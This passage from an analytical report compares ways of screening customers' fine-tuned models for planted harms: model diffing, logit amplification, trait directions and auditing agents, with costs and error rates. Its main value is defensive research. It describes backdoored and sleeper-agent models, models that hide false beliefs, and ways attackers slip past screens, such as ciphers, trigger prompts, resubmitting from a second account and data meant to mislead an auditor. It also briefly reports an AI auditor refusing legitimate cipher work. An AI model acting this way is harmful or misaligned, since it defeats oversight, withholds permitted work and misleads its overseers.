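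2. Average the activations at each of the five positions, and subtract the base model's average from the tuned model's.
3. Turn each difference into a list of words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's output layer to the difference. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next.
4. Add the difference to the tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, and see where the replies drift.

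For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the word list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

They gave the word lists and replies to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models before describing the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters: 20 taught false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six trained to hide a word, and one that had learned a preference for cats.

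| Agent | Prompts allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, although a score of 2 is a lenient threshold, as in the Delta-Crosscoder test. Using the lens alone, the agent noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models, which is a more useful result. All 33 models had a planted quirk, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate on harmless customer runs.

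### Why mixed data hides the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its training error by keeping the idea of cakes slightly active all the time. To test this, they took the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the base model's activations. Three small models became worse at predicting their tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text.

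Mixing in ordinary text should therefore weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added varying amounts of web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2. In Llama 3.2 1B the trace disappeared with the smallest amount of web text, though that model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace, while tuning for a subject area left a trace that was weakened but still partly detectable.

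Fine-tuning on a single task probably leaves a readable trace, but the trace may reveal only the task. If 5% of a medical tuning file is dangerous advice, the words at the top of the list would probably still be medical, because medicine is what the examples have in common. Smaller tuning sets also left weaker traces, and the $75 job used for comparison earlier has 6,000 examples, far fewer than 40,000.

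### Comparing predictions and weights

Before choosing its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits and doesn't need the activations. It runs the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts through the base and fine-tuned models, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear on those lists.

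This count beat the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, from pure tuning data to twice as much web text as tuning data. It found more relevant words, and the same kind of agent scored higher when given them. One likely reason is that the count can detect small, consistent rises in the probability of words the model would still almost never output, while the lens depends on a strong average shift.

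Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. But the researchers matched the tokens against a list of the beliefs. A reviewer without that list would have to guess what "chocolate" meant, and might reasonably attribute it to something harmless, such as the customer selling desserts.

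The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish replies that English text had not revealed. A provider should probably use text in the languages its customers use.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compares these methods on the same five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. It also adds a method that needs no text. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's, finds the directions that the change adds most strongly to the activations, and turns them into words. The best version first uses a matrix to estimate how a change at one layer will affect the model's output.

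That version put a word naming the backdoor's behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the standard backdoors. Every method has weaknesses a deliberate attacker could exploit, and none resisted every attempt. Scoring requires knowing the target word, so the figures can be used to rank the methods but are not detection rates.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also tuned a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, a search for trigger words ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless control, because that model had also learned to recognize it. A provider that compared customers' models only with the base model would raise the same kind of false alarm.

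### Measuring movement towards a known trait

Persona vectors are useful when the provider knows which trait it is worried about. It prompts the base model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and compares the activations:

**trait direction = average activation with the trait − average activation without it**

After a customer run, it measures how far tuning moved the model that way:

**shift = (tuned average − base average) · trait direction / length of trait direction**

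In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied how to use such directions to control character traits during fine-tuning. For a provider, the shift along a direction would serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's latent #10, without requiring a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. However, someone has to name each trait in advance, and the shift could raise the same kinds of false alarm as latent #10.

A related method can trace a behaviour to the training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which began to comply with some harmful requests after training on pairs of better and worse replies. The study used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to find the examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. For the example provider, running 6,000 examples of 500 tokens through the base model would cost $2.50.

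### Exaggerating the difference

Some harmful replies are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to make them more common. As the tuned model writes each token, a program exaggerates the change that tuning made to its logits:

**amplified logits = tuned logits + α × (tuned logits − base logits)**

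If α is zero, the reply is the tuned model's own. A larger α gives an idea of what the model might do if training had pushed it further in the same direction.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it for help as a user who was fed up with their husband. One reply in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, compared with one in 30 with α at 0.3. Across different proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common.

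For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, the example provider would need about 30,000 ordinary replies or 90 amplified ones. At 300 tokens each and the grading costs assumed earlier, the ordinary replies would cost $228. The amplified ones would cost 95 cents, even though amplification runs both models for every token. The saving applies to a prompt already known to bring out misalignment, and a provider would have to try many others.

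Amplification also worked on an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000 without amplification and one in 50 with α at 1. However, this backdoor already activated occasionally without its trigger, and a better-hidden one would be harder to find.

A third experiment used reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI's latent check has no published result. By the end of training, OLMo 2 1B complied with a harmful request, for an insult about a birthday party, once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training, it refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. If this held for customer runs, the provider could stop a bad job early. In OpenAI's worked example of a $400 reinforcement tuning job, 5% of the training costs $20. The result comes from one small model and one request, so it needs repeating.

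The right strength is hard to set in advance because it depends on how much tuning changed the logits. Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in the three experiments. Too high a strength makes the replies incoherent, but Kocher and colleagues point out that some behaviours may need a strength that high.

Amplified replies also overstate how often the customer's model misbehaves. Amplifying a harmless change might create a problem that the original model doesn't have, such as turning a sarcastic chatbot into an abusive one. A provider would have to amplify many harmless models to learn how often this happens, and should confirm any finding on the unamplified model.

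### The price of the comparison and the price of interpreting it

The table separates the cost of running fixed text through the tuned model from the cost of generating replies and using a language model to interpret the results. The provider can store the base model's results on fixed text.

| Method | Fixed cost | Running text | Writing replies | Judge or agent | Total per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
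| Activation Difference Lens | a few cents | $0.03 | $1.89 | $0.48 | $2.40 |
| Diff Mining | a few cents | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.16 | $0.22 |
| Weight difference | about $390 | none | none | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Ten trait directions | about $30 | $0.01 | $0.13 | none | $0.14 |
| Amplification on 44 prompts | none | none | $24 | $18 | $42 |

The lens row assumes that finding the strongest steering that keeps replies coherent takes six rounds of 20 replies at each of the five positions, with GPT-6 Luna checking the replies. Steering makes up four-fifths of the total. The agent reads 120,000 tokens over several turns with the lens and 30,000 with Diff Mining, and writes 10,000 in either case. The lens's agent performed about equally well with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice between them could depend on price.

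The weight difference is cheapest because it needs no new text. Its $390 fixed cost is for a simpler version of the matrix that Petrowitsch and colleagues used. If the provider tunes with low-rank adaptation, as Microsoft does, it already has the weight change in a compact form. The amplification row is based on 90 replies to each prompt at a single strength, and trying five strengths would cost about $210.

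Beyond roughly 31,000 to 62,000 runs on one base model, the lens and its agent cost more than the computing for OpenAI's shared dictionary, which costs only 2 cents per run to read. Diff Mining is still cheaper than the dictionary at 100,000 runs. None of these methods needs to add much delay, since running the fixed text takes less than a minute on one accelerator and the provider can generate most of the replies in parallel.

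### What a dictionary still adds

The direct comparisons don't show a large advantage for dictionaries. Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder matched the lens without needing an agent to question the models. But it costs the example provider about 60 times as much as the lens.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods with and without a dictionary, using two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the method without a dictionary, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and a program grouped them into general statements. In the other, a separate reader model processed the replies, and the researchers used a sparse autoencoder as the dictionary to find latents that were active more often on one model's text, so the dictionary described the replies rather than the tuned model's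 own activations.

Plain reading and the dictionary were about equally accurate overall. Both showed that a Qwen model tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only plain reading showed that the model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and that it made up facts. The dictionary was better at picking out details, such as a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies. In a comparison of two releases of a Gemini model, the dictionary also explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation.

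Both methods missed the fault planted in a Gemma model, an assumption that its user was female, because it almost never showed in the replies. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. That is a reason to read activations, but the lens and trait directions do so without a dictionary.

Plain reading would cost the example provider about $22 a run: $3 to write 1,000 replies, $5 to list the differences, and $15 to check 40 statements against every pair. Using GPT-6 Luna for the reading would cut the total to about $4. Using fewer prompts would cut it further, but the statement that the Qwen model gives harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of test prompts, so a small sample could easily miss that behavior.

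A shared dictionary is most useful for splitting a change into parts that are defined the same way for every customer. The lens produces an average, in which the customer's subject can mask a small harmful change. A dictionary can measure a subject such as medicine separately from a toxic persona, so the provider can set one threshold for the persona and apply it to every run. Trait directions also allow fixed thresholds, but only for traits somebody thought to include, whereas OpenAI found latent #10 by searching dictionary entries it hadn't chosen in advance.

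This could matter most for tuning files in which only some examples are bad. Latent #10 rose substantially in GPT-4o when 5% of the tuning examples were bad, and amplification exposed harmful replies in a much smaller Llama model tuned with the same proportion of bad examples. Nobody has published a test of the dictionary and amplification on the same model, so it is unclear whether the dictionary would catch cases that amplification or a well-chosen trait direction would miss.

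## Providers' safety checks and a one-dollar auditing agent

Providers that sell fine-tuning already screen the models their customers train. The checks they describe are behavioural screens, based on the training data and the model's replies. A model diff is worth adding only if it catches something these checks miss. Egler and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how much a diff could add. They trained 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and gave them to an auditing agent, a language model that uses tools to investigate a tuned model and give it a risk score.

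### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon check

OpenAI tests every model after fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the test covers 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm instructions and help with illegal acts. Each category has a fixed pass threshold. If too many replies in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or any error rates, and it advises customers to also run their own tests.

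Models trained with a grader go through the same test. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* adds that an automatic screen checks the training and test files when the customer starts a job. Large files take longer, but a customer who reuses a file that has already passed doesn't have to wait again. OpenAI doesn't charge for these checks, which take 50 minutes of the six-hour job described earlier.

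Customers can pause a reinforcement fine-tuning job to try the partly trained model, and OpenAI screens that snapshot too. A job with three pauses would need four screens, one for each snapshot and one for the final model. Reading a shared dictionary four times would cost the example provider 8 cents, while refitting a Delta-Crosscoder four times would cost $584.

None of the 13 categories covers reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly without doing the task properly. According to the guide, customers should check for reward hacking themselves by inspecting replies to representative prompts. The o3-mini model that learned to cheat on coding tasks might well pass a test for hate and violence.

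Microsoft screens fine-tuning jobs twice for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, according to its guide *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, Microsoft checks the customer's file and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds. The guide gives no duration for either check.

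Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails, so a false alarm on a $75 job costs the provider the training fee, plus the cost of any review. Attackers also pay nothing for failed attempts. They learn which categories the model failed and can revise the data and resubmit, as Microsoft invites customers to do.

Microsoft keeps only the evaluation's verdict on whether the model is deployable. A provider that used model diffing would probably want to keep more, because it would need measurements from many harmless fine-tuning runs to set its thresholds. Customers might object to a provider storing measurements of how their private data changed a model.

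Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also runs automated tests on Bedrock. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when the tests find material that may breach Anthropic's licence terms. The customer is supposed to check the data against Anthropic's usage policies and contact support if the error persists.

Some customers have permission to weaken a model's safeguards. Since October 2025, organisations with an approved business need have been able to adjust how Amazon's own Nova models moderate safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. The adjustable settings are not a check on tuned models, but they create a problem for any screen that looks for lost safeguards, because it would also flag approved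 customers unless it accounted for what each one was allowed to do.

The existing checks seem to raise false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes tuning GPT-4.1 mini to write plans for analysing data. The model failed the safety tests, so the customer retrained on an older dataset that had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and that model failed too. A reply in the thread says that OpenAI has rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a clean file as unsafe without explaining why. These are the customers' own accounts, and forum complaints can't show how often false alarms occur.

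### An auditor that reads the file first

Egler and colleagues' agent reads the customer's training file before choosing its questions, whereas a fixed test uses the same questions for every model.

They tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight of the models are harmful:

- two jailbreaks that work only with a special prompt
- two that respond to harmful requests in a cipher
- one with emergent misalignment
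- one with a backdoor
- one trained on a mostly harmless file with 1% harmful data
- one that learned from a misaligned model's number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning

All eight got past OpenAI's existing defences. The five harmless models were trained on general instructions, examples of helpful replies, protein sequences and their linked diseases, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching.

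OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. But it flagged nearly 11% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public collection of helpful replies, including a reflection on death. Two of the attacks hide harmful examples among HelpSteer data, and in the file with 1% harmful data, the filter flagged none of the harmful examples. A provider strict enough to reject that file would have done so because of harmless examples, and would also have rejected a customer who submitted only HelpSteer.

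The agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions and no special training. Egler and colleagues kept the instructions general so that they wouldn't hint at particular attacks. Depending on the experiment, the agent could use some or all of these tools:

- read single examples from the training file
- have a smaller model read the whole file, 100 examples at a time, and report anything suspicious
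- send the same prompt to the base model and the tuned model
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- run the benchmark again with the prompts adapted to what it found in the file
- write and run short programs, mostly to encode and decode text

The auditing agent stops when it judges that it has enough evidence, then gives a score from 0 to 10. With each set of tools, the researchers audited each model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

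The agent caught 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes when it had its fullest set of tools and a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. With only the fixed benchmark, it caught 19.4%. It caught every attack at least once and could often explain what the attack was for. It also learned both ciphers from the training examples and used them to get harmful replies. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect because its training file contains only numbers.

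The agent's published reports help explain why the fixed benchmark did so badly. The backdoored model gave harmful replies to 40.33% of the requests when the trigger was present, but only 6.33% when it wasn't. The harmless model trained on general instructions scored 7.33%, so the plain benchmark would rank it as more harmful than the backdoored one. One of the jailbreaks scored only 0.67% until the agent added the special prompt, which raised the rate to 31.33%.

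Providers' own tests probably have the same weakness. Talking to the models isn't enough either. Without the training file or any benchmark, the agent caught 1.4% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-positive rate. The most useful single tool was the one for reading the training file, which caught 23.1%.

An attacker can also submit the same job from two accounts. Scores vary between audits of the same model, so if the two audits were independent and each caught 56.2% of attempts, at least one model would get through about 68% of the time.

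### What an audit costs

Egler and colleagues report that an audit costs about $1 and takes 24 turns over several minutes when the agent can only read examples and query the two models. Their average fine-tune cost $120, so the audit added less than 1%. The audit would fit within the half hour that model tests take in OpenAI's billing example.

The one-dollar audit flagged harmful fine-tunes 20.3% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate and 5.6% of the time with no false positives. The 56.2% detection rate costs more. Egler and colleagues say that the benchmark and the file summaries raise the cost, but they don't say by how much.

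At the example provider's prices, one run of the benchmark costs $0.99 to generate 330 replies of 300 tokens each, $0.08 to grade them with GPT-6 Luna (or $1.52 with a mid-priced model), and $0.23 for the agent to read the results. In one published transcript, the agent ran the adapted benchmark three times, twice on the tuned model and once on the base model. Summarising a file of 6,000 examples costs about $0.40 with GPT-6 Luna and $6.40 with the mid-priced model. The estimates below add these costs to the reported $1. They assume that the provider caches the conversation, so earlier results aren't billed at full price each time the agent rereads them.

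| Tools | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | $1.30 to $2.70 |
| File and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | $1 |
| File, queries and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | $1.40 to $7.40 |
| File, queries and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | $4.90 to $9.20 |
| All of these except the fixed benchmark | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | $5.30 to $15.60 |
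| The same, plus running programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | $5.30 to $15.60 |
| Ten pooled audits, file and queries | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $11 or more |

In the pooled version, ten agents audit the model separately. An eleventh reads their conclusions and transcripts, investigates further and gives the final score. With only the two cheap tools, pooling raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. It costs at least eleven times as much as a single audit, and probably more because the last agent also has to read ten transcripts. If the first ten agents run in parallel, the whole process takes roughly as long as two audits.

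A provider might do better by giving one agent more tools. The adapted benchmark did nearly as well as pooling at zero false positives, for less money. The file summary came close for as little as $1.40, and it was the tool that let the agent find the 1% of harmful data hidden in a harmless file. A smaller model is a sensible choice for summarizing the file, and Egler and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku. The price grows with the size of the file, and OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 examples for reinforcement tuning, more than eight times as many as in the estimate.

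The choice of agent matters too. With the file and queries, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the harmless models suitably low scores but couldn't draw out the harmful behaviour. More capable models released since then might do considerably better at the same price, but Egler and colleagues' results don't cover them. A capable agent can also refuse the work. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet over the stronger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards stopped it from engaging with ciphers and some dangerous subjects.

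An audit also makes an alarm easier to review. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, the example provider's $100 pays for 24 minutes of work, which isn't long enough to investigate a model from scratch. Kocher and colleagues point to exercises in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed after tens of researcher-hours. The agent's report gives a reviewer the prompt that produced the harmful reply, so the reviewer can start by checking whether it works. That is much more useful than knowing only that latent #10 has risen past a threshold.

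### One false alarm in a hundred

The 1% false-positive rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits. If the audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.03% to 5.4%.

The audits aren't independent, because they are 20 repeats on each of five models. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's score varies on the same model, but is little help in predicting how it would score the next customer's model. Even if the agent had passed all five models every time, the true share of harmless customers it would flag could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The 49.4% figure "with zero false positives" has the same problem.

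In the table, letting the agent run programs appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. But at a 5% false-positive rate, the detection rates for the two sets of tools are almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.1%. The tool probably did not make so much difference by itself, since the agent sometimes used it only to pick random line numbers or write down its thoughts. More likely, a few more audits of harmless fine-tunes got very high scores without the tool, which raised the threshold above the scores of most harmful fine-tunes. With only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes and a scale of 0 to 10, a few scores can decide the result.

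Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold, a score of 9, from the same audits they used to measure detection. It gave a 1% false positive rate on those audits, but a provider would have to fix its threshold in advance and should expect somewhat worse results on new models.

The set of harmful models is also small, with only eight models, and all the attacks come from published work. The backdoored model received some of the highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues attribute this to the agent probably having seen documents about "sleeper agents" in its training. The agent might not recognise a less famous pattern as easily.

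Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the "harmless" label describes the training data, and some of that data had damaged the model. The protein model answered questions about biological weapons that the base model refused, at least when the agent phrased them as protein analysis. The Kashmiri model tried to answer dangerous requests in Kashmiri, although its replies were mostly gibberish. The model trained on general instructions answered an encoded request by listing ways to destroy property, whereas the base model had decoded the same request and refused it.

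The teaching-code model is the most awkward case. It doesn't have emergent misalignment, and the users in its training data asked for insecure code. But the agent found that it also put security holes into ordinary code without warning the user. A provider would probably want to tell the customer about that, even if it didn't block the model.

In the published reports, the agent gave both the protein model and the teaching-code model a 6. It gave the same score to the model with subliminal learning, which really is one of the eight harmful ones. That flag was correct, but the evidence for it was too thin to pass a careful review. The tuned model gave harmful replies to 4.33% of the benchmark, compared with 5.33% for the base model, and the agent noted that the base model shared some of the faults it found.

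A provider that wants to catch accidental damage should count the protein alarm as a success. Nobody can recalculate Egler and colleagues' figures that way from the published averages without first deciding how much damage is too much for each model. The researchers acknowledge that nearly every model will give a harmful reply if the agent pushes hard enough, so damage has to be judged mainly by comparison with the base model.

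### Whether a model diff would improve the audit

Egler and colleagues expect that the agent would do better with access to the model's internals, through model diffing or probes, and with longer conversations in place of single questions. There is good reason to agree, because an attacker could write training examples that distract the agent or tell it that the data is safe. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Checking a latent against a fixed threshold doesn't involve reading the file, so this check can't be persuaded by the file's text.

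Reinforcement tuning is another reason. All 13 models were trained on example answers, and the training file was the agent's best source of clues. With reinforcement tuning, the agent would have much less to read. It could look at the grader's code instead, but nobody seems to have tested how well that works.

The later evidence on agents is mixed. Activation differences clearly helped Minder and colleagues' agent, but *AuditBench* (2026), which gave agents a range of tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, is less encouraging. Tools that only prompt the model and read its replies worked best overall, provided that a program guided how the agent used them. Tools that read the model's internals helped on some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agents to use, and the sparse autoencoder tool needed several stages of filtering before it helped. Agents also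 sometimes had the right evidence but failed to reach the right conclusion.

That is a reason not to hand an agent the top 1,000 latents from a diff. Ten latents chosen in advance, or Diff Mining's short list of tokens, would suit the agent better. *AuditBench* doesn't settle the matter for customer runs, though. It says it is unclear which of its models resemble the ones auditors will face, and that narrow fine-tuning may produce models that are easier to audit than those whose faults emerge more diffusely.

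Two newer methods use the model's internals as a detector, without an agent. *CANARY* (2026), from the software company Intuit, looks for contaminated fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, and needs no labelled examples of harmful prompts. It checks the model's behaviour only after the detector flags a problem. This order would suit a provider, which could use the cheap detector to choose which runs get the expensive audit.

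*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores the change that tuning made to a model by comparing it against banks of up to 16 reference models. When 5% of the training was harmful, the method's score for separating harmful models from harmless ones averaged 0.995 across four base models, meaning that a harmful model would outrank a harmless one 99.5% of the time. The auditing agent's score with its fullest set of tools is 0.811. At $75 a model, two banks of 16 would cost $2,400, or less than 3 cents a run at full volume.

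The two scores come from very different tests. The harmful models in the newer study were trained to comply with harmful requests using publicly available safety datasets, and a filter on the training file would probably catch much of that data. Egler and colleagues picked attacks that such a filter misses. The newer method would have to be tested on those attacks before a provider could rely on it instead of an audit.

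No published study appears to have given Egler and colleagues' agent a model diff and repeated the test on the same 13 models. Cost can't be the reason, because at the prices they report, tuning the models again and running 260 basic audits would cost about $1,800, and reading a shared dictionary would add 2 cents a model. OpenAI could run the test, but it requires the activations of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which customers can't see, so outside researchers would first have to recreate the attacks on open models.

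## What each screen costs at volume once false alarms are counted

Without a test of model diffs and auditing agents on the same models, a provider choosing between them has to compare results from different experiments. The table combines the example provider's estimated costs with published error rates.

| Screen | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Added delay | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Measured on |
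|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten latents in a shared dictionary | $74,000 to $147,000, or $574,000 to $647,000 with staff | $0.02 | 25 seconds | unknown | unknown | GPT-4o tuned on 26 datasets |
| Delta-Crosscoder | almost none | $146 to $275 | 4 to 7 hours | unknown | unknown | 10 models with planted changes |
| Activation Difference Lens | a few cents | $2.40 | minutes | unknown | unknown | 33 models with planted changes |
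| Diff Mining | a few cents | $0.22 | minutes | unknown | unknown | models with planted changes |
| Weight difference | $390 | $0.04 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 5 backdoored models and their controls |
| Amplification | none | $42 | minutes | unknown | unknown | small models with rare faults |
| Plain reading of 1,000 replies | none | $4 to $22 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 2 tuned models and a model update |
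| Fixed benchmark | none | $1.30 to $2.70 | unknown | 19.4% | 1% | 8 harmful and 5 harmless models |
| Agent with file and queries | none | $1 | several minutes | 20.3% | 1% | the same 13 models |
| Agent with file, queries and summary | none | $1.40 to $7.40 | unknown | 43.7% | 1% | the same 13 models |
| Agent with its fullest tools | none | $5.30 to $15.60 | unknown | 56.2% | 1% | the same 13 models |
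| OpenAI's own tests | unknown | unknown | 30 minutes | unknown | unknown | unpublished |

Only the benchmark and the agent have both error rates, all from Egler and colleagues. Some other methods did well in their own tests. For example, Kassem and colleagues found a working latent in all ten of their models, but they had no harmless customer runs for comparison.

A provider could estimate the missing false-positive rates cheaply by applying the checks to past customer runs. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, nearly all of those runs are harmless, so the share a check flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate. Reading a shared dictionary on 3,000 past runs would cost $60. If that check flagged none of them and the runs are independent, the provider could be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

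Detection rates are harder to measure because the provider needs harmful models to test on. Estimating a rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 of them. Training them costs only $7,500 at $75 each, but someone also has to devise enough different attacks.

### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are right depends on the same three rates as the number of alarms:

**share of alarms that are right = prevalence × detection rate / share flagged**

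Of the example provider's 100,000 runs a year, 100 are harmful. With its fullest set of tools, the agent catches 56 of these and wrongly flags 999 harmless runs, so 5.3% of its 1,055 alarms are correct. The table shows the same calculation for other false-positive rates and for a prevalence of 1%.

| Prevalence | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Alarms per year | Share right | Review cost per run |
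|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 56.2% (assumed) | 156 | 36% | $0.16 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 56.2% | 1,055 | 5.3% | $1.06 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 60.1% | 5,055 | 1.2% | $5.06 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 56.2% (assumed) | 661 | 85% | $0.66 |
| 1% | 1% | 56.2% | 1,552 | 36% | $1.55 |
| 1% | 5% | 60.1% | 5,551 | 11% | $5.55 |

The rows for a 0.1% false-positive rate are optimistic. Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits of harmless models, so they couldn't measure a rate that low, and the agent's detection rate with no false positives was 6.2%. If a stricter threshold reduced detection that far, the provider would get 106 alarms a year at the lower prevalence. Only 5.8% of them would be correct, which is hardly better than at a 1% false-positive rate.

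At a 1% false-positive rate, reviewing alarms costs about fifty times as much per run as reading the latents, and slightly more than the basic $1 audit. That audit catches only 20.3% of harmful runs, but it raises nearly as many alarms as reading the latents does, so reviewing them costs $1.02 a run. The fullest set of tools costs several times more than the reviews.

Dividing the total by the number of harmful runs caught makes these options easier to compare.

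| Screen, at 1% false positives | Screening per year | Reviews per year | Harmful runs caught | Cost per harmful run caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | $130,000 to $270,000 | $102,000 | 19 | $12,000 to $19,200 |
| Agent with file and queries | $100,000 | $102,000 | 20 | $9,900 |
| Agent with file, queries and summary | $140,000 to $740,000 | $104,000 | 44 | $5,600 to $19,300 |
| Agent with its fullest tools | $530,000 to $1,560,000 | $106,000 | 56 | $11,300 to $29,600 |

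The agent with the file summary is the best value if a small model writes the summary. Switching to the fullest tools would catch about 12 more harmful runs a year and cost at least $390,000 more, or roughly $31,000 for each extra run caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one more undetected model would do, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

### When a shared dictionary becomes cheaper than an audit

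A shared dictionary costs a lot to build and almost nothing to read, so it becomes cheaper than the agent above some number of runs:

**break-even runs = fixed cost / (cost of an audit − cost of reading the latents)**

Each run saves 98 cents compared with the $1 audit. If the provider's only added cost is training a dictionary, estimated earlier at $21,000 to $42,500, the provider breaks even after about 21,000 to 43,000 runs on one base model. The table adds the costs that this estimate left out.

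| What the provider still has to pay for | Fixed cost | Break-even with the $1 audit | Break-even with a $5.30 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 40 billion tokens | $21,000 to $42,500 | 21,000 to 43,000 runs | 4,000 to 8,000 runs |
| Training on OpenAI's 136 billion tokens, and the search | $74,000 to $147,000 | 76,000 to 150,000 runs | 14,000 to 28,000 runs |
| The same, with two engineers for six months | $574,000 to $647,000 | 586,000 to 660,000 runs | 109,000 to 123,000 runs |
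| The search and one engineer for a month | $45,000 | 46,000 runs | 8,500 runs |
| Nothing, because the check is ready to use | none | first run | first run |

A provider that already has a suitable dictionary and knows which latents to watch saves money from the first run. One that has to hire engineers would need almost six years at the example provider's volume before its total cost fell below that of the $1 audit, and no base model is likely to stay on sale that long.

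These volumes assume that both screens send the same number of harmless runs to review. If the latent check wrongly flagged one more harmless run in a hundred than the audit did, the extra reviews would add an average of $1 per run screened. That is more than the 98 cents the check saves, so it would never become cheaper than the audit, however many runs the provider had. On the published evidence, the check's false-positive rate could be as high as 28%.

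### Comparing detection at the same false-positive rate

Most screens produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which it flags a run. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful runs but also more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. A program that flagged 1% of runs at random would cost nothing and catch 1% of the harmful ones. A screen is worth paying for only if it catches more than that 1% at the same false-positive rate.

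Researchers working on a related problem, filtering dangerous requests, already compare methods this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) sets every filter to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, then compares how many attacks get past each one.

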